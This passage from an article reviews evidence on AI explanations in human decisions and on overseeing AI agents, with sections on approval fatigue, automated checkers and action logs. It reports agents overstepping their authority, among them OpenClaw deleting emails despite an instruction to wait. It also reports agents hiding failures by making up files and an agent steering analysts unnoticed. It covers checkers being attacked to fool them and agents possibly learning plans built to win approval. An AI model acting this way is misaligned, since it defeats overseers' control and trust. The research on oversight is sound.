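| AI with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI with explanations against AI advice alone, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | Fewer | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Most of the benefit clearly comes from the advice. But the comparisons with no help and with advice alone don't cover exactly the same experiments, so subtracting one result from the other would be misleading.

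If the standard deviation of people's scores on a task is 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.52 means about five more correct decisions in every hundred, and a difference of 0.09 means about one more. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group with explanations will do better than one from the group with advice alone only about 52.5% of the time. One more correct decision in a hundred could still matter to a hospital that makes 50,000 decisions a year, provided that reading the explanations takes little time.

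Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or dropping participants afterwards. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the interval includes zero, so the remaining evidence is compatible with both no benefit and a gain of 0.15.

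The form of the explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. All the studies used classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as writing a report or planning a purchase.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

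*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applies a higher standard to 106 experiments: complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size 0.23), although they did better than people without an AI (0.64). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares results across experiments with different tasks, while Haag compared groups within the same study.

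Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. Working together produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy by themselves and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy by themselves and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

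Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations may not give that judgment to people who lack it, because someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one may be no better at judging the AI's argument about the review.

### Agreeing more, whether the AI is right or wrong

Chance explains some of the disagreement between individual studies. To detect a true difference of 0.09 reliably, an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group, but many have only 20 to 60. Studies that small will often find a sizeable benefit or harm even when the real effect is close to zero.

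The AI's accuracy also affects the result. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. The AI did better alone than with a person in all eight. In a study of deceptive reviews, for instance, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

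Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge reviews of beer and books, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. But explanations added no significant benefit over showing how confident the AI was. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

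For a choice between two answers, a simple formula gives the net effect:

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer is right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 4 points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. The same explanation can therefore look useful in one experiment and useless in another if the researchers included different proportions of AI errors.

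*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so every increase in agreement with the AI counted as an improvement. The study can't show what would happen if a doctor received a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation.

Language models make convincing explanations easy to produce. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. It explained its predictions in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Each of the 320 participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of these three kinds of explanation.

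None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive ones would make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion didn't increase agreement further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious.

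### When a heat map helps

Some experiments have found much larger benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps on people doing their normal kind of work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and half also saw a heat map marking the areas that had influenced that score.

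The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. Only 28 of the 200 boards had defects, so a worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of just 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
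|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Average time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

An explanation should help people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Heat maps helped the factory workers do both, and they took no longer to decide. Radiologists with heat maps improved because they accepted more right answers, but they overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes.

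Part of the benefit was that people stopped making the AI's results worse. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, and both groups with heat maps did only slightly better. Neither experiment included people working without AI, so the experiments can't establish complementary performance.

The heat map probably worked well in the factory because it showed workers where to look. They also had a picture of a faultless board, so they could compare the marked spot with the picture and see whether a component was missing. This fits the earlier finding that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Online workers with no experience of circuit boards improved by 6.3 percentage points on the same task, nearly as much as the factory workers, which also suggests that the heat map's benefit didn't depend on an expert's ability to assess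 the AI's reasoning.

A heat map is much less useful if the marked area doesn't settle the question. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were about 73% accurate without help. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them.

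The researchers also trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not prevent the drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

To benefit from that heat map, a clinician would have to notice that the AI was relying on bone, know that bone density indicates age, conclude that the AI was using age as a shortcut, and then make the diagnosis without it. A factory worker only has to look at the marked spot. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means, and few clinicians in this experiment may have had enough practice with heat maps to do so.

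The clinicians' experience with the accurate model was more typical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

### Shapes and arguments

A written explanation may likewise suit some tasks better than others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with students on visual puzzles, where they had to work out which pattern of shapes completed a grid, and on LSAT logic questions. In both experiments, each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of the ten problems.

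Students solved 24.6% of the puzzles without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with various kinds of AI support. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer brought no significant benefit over the answer alone. The group that read explanations written by a language model corrected 13 of the 80 AI mistakes it saw (16.2%), while the group that saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%).

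That gap is weak evidence against explanations, even though it looks large. The differences in corrected mistakes across all four kinds of AI support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups may have seen different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot.

The logic questions produced the opposite pattern:

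| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. They were more likely to accept its right answers and to correct its wrong ones, though they still missed more than half of its mistakes. The advantage in accuracy was large and statistically significant, even though the groups were small.

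Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A student can compare an argument with the text of a logic question line by line, but has to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture. The probabilities also differed between the tasks. On the logic questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so a student could not rely on the probability to spot errors.

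Task type can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no significant benefit from explanations. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that study, and these helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. A newer model may write clearer explanations, or ones whose mistakes are easier to see. To separate the effects of task and model, researchers would have to give people the same explanations, from the same model, on both kinds of problem.

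### What accuracy leaves out

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. A doctor whose confidence rises in this way may skip a test that would have revealed a mistake.

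Explanations also take time, if people read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. Text explanations roughly quadrupled the time spent on the final choice, but people still spent less than five seconds on it in 44.8% of cases. When the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, 87% of participants missed it.

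Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because the hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, which left little reason to read further. People who decided quickly were also at least as accurate as those who took longer. But if people read explanations only when they disagree with the AI, the explanations can't help them catch a mistake they share with it.

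Marusich and colleagues found that extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to answer. The full delay was longer than they measured, because the explanation appeared word by word and they started timing only once it was complete.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide changes in fairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the public to decide whether to grant parole. Participants made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates fell from 27 percentage points alone to 17 with advice and 11 with both advice and the chart.

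Most or all of that improvement could come from the study's design. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and gaps between groups look larger when there are fewer decisions. A participant with no racial bias and a 60% chance of being right about each candidate would, by luck alone, show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but the measured gaps are very close to what luck would produce.

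The advice and charts were also artificial. The researchers made the advice right half the time and generated the charts with random numbers. Participants rated the system with the chart as harder to use. The question is still a good one, and giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would test it much better.

Most experiments are also too short to show what people could learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

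When people had explanations and feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. Berger and colleagues think people can use explanations to work out when to trust an AI, but only if they learn whether its answers were right. A radiologist who sees a hundred heat maps and later learns the diagnoses could discover that the AI is usually wrong when it marks the edge of a lung.

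The evidence for this is still thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was correct, and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy, though 20 decisions may be too few to learn from.

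### A trial of explanations with feedback

A trial could randomly assign people to four groups: AI advice alone, advice with explanations, advice with feedback, and advice with both. It should run for several weeks and use professionals doing familiar work where the right answer is soon known, such as factory inspection. The AI should make about as many mistakes as it does in practice, and every group should see the same ones.

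At the end, everyone would work through new cases without feedback. Some cases should include a kind of mistake that the AI had not made before, to test whether people had learned how it works or just memorised its weak spots. Others should come without AI advice, to show whether people had become better or worse at the job itself. The researchers would record how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, and how long they took.

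The comparison by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback makes explanations more useful. Detecting an effect as large as the comparison suggests would take about 90 people in each group, and detecting one a third as large would take nearly 800. The need for so many people may be why no single experiment has settled the question, but a large company could run such a trial during normal work.

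Two more groups would test the rival views. One would receive the AI's track record on similar cases instead of an explanation, and the other would receive evidence for checking the answer, such as a close-up of the suspected defect beside the same part of a faultless board. If explanations with feedback led to better decisions than either the track record or the evidence, in the same amount of time, that would strongly support the view that people need to follow the AI's reasoning. If the close-up worked just as well, people doing this kind of work would need evidence they could check, but not the AI's reasoning.

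### From single predictions to agents

Nearly all these experiments end with a person accepting or rejecting one answer. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. But someone working with an agent can do more than agree or disagree. If an explanation prompts the buyer to ask Corran for a quote, an experiment that records only whether the buyer accepted Arden would not measure that benefit.

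Explanations could also work less well with agents. A long task produces much more to read, and many people barely glance at the explanation of a single prediction. People can also make good work worse when they intervene, as they did when they edited an agent's plans.

The pooled evidence is too limited to settle this question. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 370 results, of which 34 concerned tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. Working with AI produced an average gain of 0.19 on these tasks. That gain could be due to chance, but it was significantly better than the average loss of 0.27 on decision tasks. Only three experiments divided a job between the person and the AI in advance.

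Research on agent displays comes somewhat closer to answering this question. In a 2016 experiment reported by the National Academies committee, Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels of transparency that Chen and colleagues had proposed. Adding the agent's reasoning to a display of its basic plans raised operators' correct use of its advice by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

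These operators became better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, unlike the participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The committee also cites a review of 15 studies, which found that transparency helps people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing. But the studies showed people widely different information, and the committee could not say which was most valuable. The results suggest that the supplier agent should show what is uncertain, for example that it found no quote from Corran and that Arden's price may no longer be valid. The buyer could act on both points before placing the order.

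## Does legibility let people oversee AI agents?

An overseer can step in before, during or after an agent's task. With the supplier agent, the overseer could approve its plan, stop an order before it goes out, or find out later why it ordered 5,000 recalled battery packs.

### Before the agent starts

At this point, the buyer needs to see how the agent has defined the task, which systems it can use and which of its steps would be irreversible. A list of permissions might show that the agent can read websites, email suppliers and place orders. A buyer who removes the permission to place orders protects the company even if the agent has misunderstood the request.

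People seem to look at plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent shows them, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. However, people can reject a plan without finding its fault, and most participants in the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues trusted the faulty plans.

An agent may also stop following instructions it understood at the start. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent started deleting emails, apparently because it lost the instruction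 to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

Yue had already stated the goal clearly, so a clearer statement would not have prevented this. Software that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have worked even if the model lost her instructions. Such limits matter because agents commonly exceed the authority users give them. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents did so in 19.2% of test runs.

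### While the agent is running

During the task, an overseer needs to know what the agent is doing, what it will do next and whether anyone could undo those actions. The overseer also needs a way to stop the agent. Yue understood the problem well enough to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had no control over it for a few minutes, while she ran to the computer it was running on.

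Many agents try to give people control by asking for permission before each action. Anthropic tested how well this works with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not really have run. They also showed the commands to an automated checker, a separate AI system that blocks risky actions. The published totals imply these results:

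| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so they would have added little as a second line of defence. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

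The testers were not protecting their own files, so people with more to lose might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the checker the default for many customers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead people to click without thinking, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

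Approval rates from everyday use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but if only 3% of requests were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 97% too. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agent-written code, in which the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points over time and the number of comments fell by 22%. Reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved.

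Experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when they see a problem. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports Anthropic's February 2026 finding that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the same research, the share was over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. The rate of interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

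This could mean that experienced users have learned when to step in. But someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt the agent. The figures therefore don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in The Greek Courier's copy, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit themselves.

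### After the agent has finished

An action log is an automatic record of what an agent did. An entry usually gives the time, the tool, what the agent entered and what came back. For the battery order, the log might look like this:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Searched for "cheapest e-bike battery" | Ten pages |
| 10:03 | Opened Arden's price list | €49 a pack |
| 10:04 | Opened Corran's website | No price found |
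| 10:05 | Opened Bexley's price list | €51 a pack |
| 10:07 | Asked to order 5,000 packs from Arden | Buyer approved after 3 seconds |

An investigator could learn a lot from this log, including that the buyer spent three seconds on a €245,000 order. But the log doesn't show why the agent dropped Corran or what it already knew about the suppliers from training. Like any record of steps, it also has no entry for the recall search the agent never made. The agent's written reasoning might fill some of these gaps, but it can also leave out what influenced the decision.

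*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that the relevant details are often spread across several components, which may change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, may then have no answer. It also cites research in which agents hid their failures, for instance by making up files. The log of an agent's actions should therefore come from the software that carries them out, not from the agent's own account.

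For some work, the overseer also has to be able to repeat the task. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that a researcher who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. For the battery order, that would mean saving copies of the suppliers' pages, because the prices may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

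An investigator could also ask the person who worked with the agent, but people may not realise how much the agent influenced them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, had 50 professional analysts use an AI coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. The data concerned an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts had to decide, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to cost.

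For each of four analytical decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The agent had less effect when it argued for a particular final recommendation, and that effect could have been due to chance. But it had already shaped the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. An exploratory analysis correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for those decisions alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

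When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were reasonable, and the analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, so accepting its suggestions wasn't a mistake. But a manager reading their explanations couldn't tell that a different coin flip might have led to the opposite advice. A record of the conversation would at least show whether the agent or the analyst suggested each choice first.

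### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this information a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for recruitment or credit decisions. Three of its articles cover different people's need to understand a system:

- **Article 13** concerns the organisation that uses the system. The developer must make the system transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limits, but its ability to explain its output only where applicable.
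- **Article 14** concerns the people who oversee the system. The developer must design it so that they can understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against over-reliance and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override, reverse or stop it.
- **Article 86** concerns people who are significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output. They can ask the organisation for an explanation of the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the Act.

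The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. They probably wouldn't apply to the supplier agent, because choosing batteries isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that chose between job applicants would probably be covered.

Article 14 comes close to making legibility a precondition for using high-risk AI, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules pay little attention to whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require for every decision. Banks (*Humans-around-the-loop*, 2026) adds that good oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the person and the system. For example, doctors might have found the bias in the hospital program that predicted cost if they had compared cases with data scientists.

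The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but not how it had reached her score.

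An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula and the value the agency had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

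The explanation therefore has to be both faithful and legible. The Court didn't require the agency to give CK the expert's list, so she might need a regulator or judge to check whether the explanation was true. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

### Explanations that don't help anyone contest a decision

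Critics think a company could satisfy these laws without helping the person it turned down. SmarterArticles reports that the legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that researchers in Germany found that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €200 more a month. This explanation is easy to understand and may be true, but if the bank has the right salary on file, the applicant still can't tell whether the €200 should have mattered or whether the bank treats other people the same way.

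The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of the right to this information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, so an explanation that doesn't help them do so is inadequate. An explanation doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. If the bank has last year's salary on file, the applicant can see from the €200 figure exactly what to correct. In CK's case, the Court held that the agency had to explain how it had reached the actual result when its own account suggested the opposite.

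This reply is convincing when the data are wrong or the company's account contradicts itself, but less so when a company applies an unfair rule to accurate data. Exposing an unfair rule usually takes records of many people's cases, which a regulator can obtain more easily than a rejected applicant can. People can also ask for a human review under the GDPR. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit rules have extended the rights to an explanation and a review to credit assessments that are only partly automated.

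### How agents can make people worse overseers

A company could provide all this information and its overseers might still be unable to use it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes oversight difficult. Users have to do their own work while approving the agent's actions, judging its results and anticipating harm. The agent produces information faster than anyone can review it, and it interrupts so often with requests that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

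Long use may also erode the skills people need to oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they have to take over in the rare, difficult cases that require the most skill. People who use an agent from the start may never learn to do the work well enough to judge the agent's.

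Training could make matters worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans. Those plans would make it even easier for people to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is also indirect, because much of it comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own reports. There is better evidence that expertise matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals completed the same data science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into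 parts and examined the agent's work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise in the task. But an AI judged both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so it may have rated people as more expert because their sessions went well.

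Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. An agent could ask people to record their own choice before it makes a recommendation. Doing this might have shown the analysts in the farming study when they were changing their minds. The agent could also group related actions into a single review and require approval only for consequential steps. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for speed. They could also plant known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this is a form of workplace surveillance.

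Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but not sufficient, because explanations still need an attentive reader, and no display can give an exhausted employee a break or stop a manager from rewarding speed. They have not tested their proposals as a package, so it isn't clear which ones would be worth the time they take.

### When there is too much to read

In the sessions Anthropic studied, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and a typical session had about four prompts. That is roughly 9,600 words per session, which would take 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A company with 1,000 such sessions a day would need more than 80 full-time employees just to read the output.

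People overseeing AI agents will rely on summaries or other AIs to decide what to look at. Claude Code already does this. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated checker by default instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the checker. But the sample included only sessions that a safety system had flagged, and the two modes weren't assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the users or their tasks.

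The company also tested the checker's reliability by having Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attack it with cases designed to fool it. After improvements, the checker missed 7% of these cases, down from 12%.

An AI that writes summaries needs similar tests. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a month, of which ten contain a serious fault. An AI reads the logs and flags nine of the ten faulty tasks, along with 20 of the 990 sound ones. The overseer has 29 logs to read instead of 1,000. But if the overseer also checks a random 50 of the 971 unflagged logs, the chance of finding the remaining fault is only about 5%. The company would learn more by planting 100 known faults and counting how many the AI finds.

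The AI that reads the logs also shouldn't rely on the agent's interpretation of the task. If it, too, interprets "best" as cheapest, it may summarise the battery order as a success. It needs the buyer's original request, the company's purchasing rules and the raw log to report that the agent never searched for recalls. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend checking summaries against the raw logs for differences between what the agent reported and what it did.

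Willison would rather limit the damage an agent could do. The checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so he is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The buyer could, for example, let the agent prepare orders but not send them. The buyer would still have to judge whether Arden was the right supplier, but would have far fewer actions to watch.

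### How to tell whether oversight works

Having a log or an approval button doesn't mean that anyone can use it in time. Companies could test this with drills. Before a task, they could give an agent the wrong goal and see whether the overseer notices. During another, they could insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and measure how long it takes to stop the agent. After a task with a known fault, they could give an investigator the log and see whether the investigator finds the cause.

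Drills should include plenty of sound work, to expose overseers who catch faults only by stopping everything. To test whether legibility helps, a company could randomly assign some overseers to see the agent's goal, sources and reasons, and others to see only a request to approve or the checker's warnings. It would then compare the faults caught in time, the good work stopped by mistake and the hours spent. Raising the share of dangerous commands that people catch from 14% to 30% would be a clear improvement, and a test with about 105 people in each group, each facing one such command, would usually detect it.

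The company should repeat the drills after six months and also have the overseers do some of the work without AI. A display that helps in the first week may stop helping once people are used to it, and their own skills may decline in the meantime. The drills should use the devices people normally carry. Yue could have discovered on a test inbox that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.
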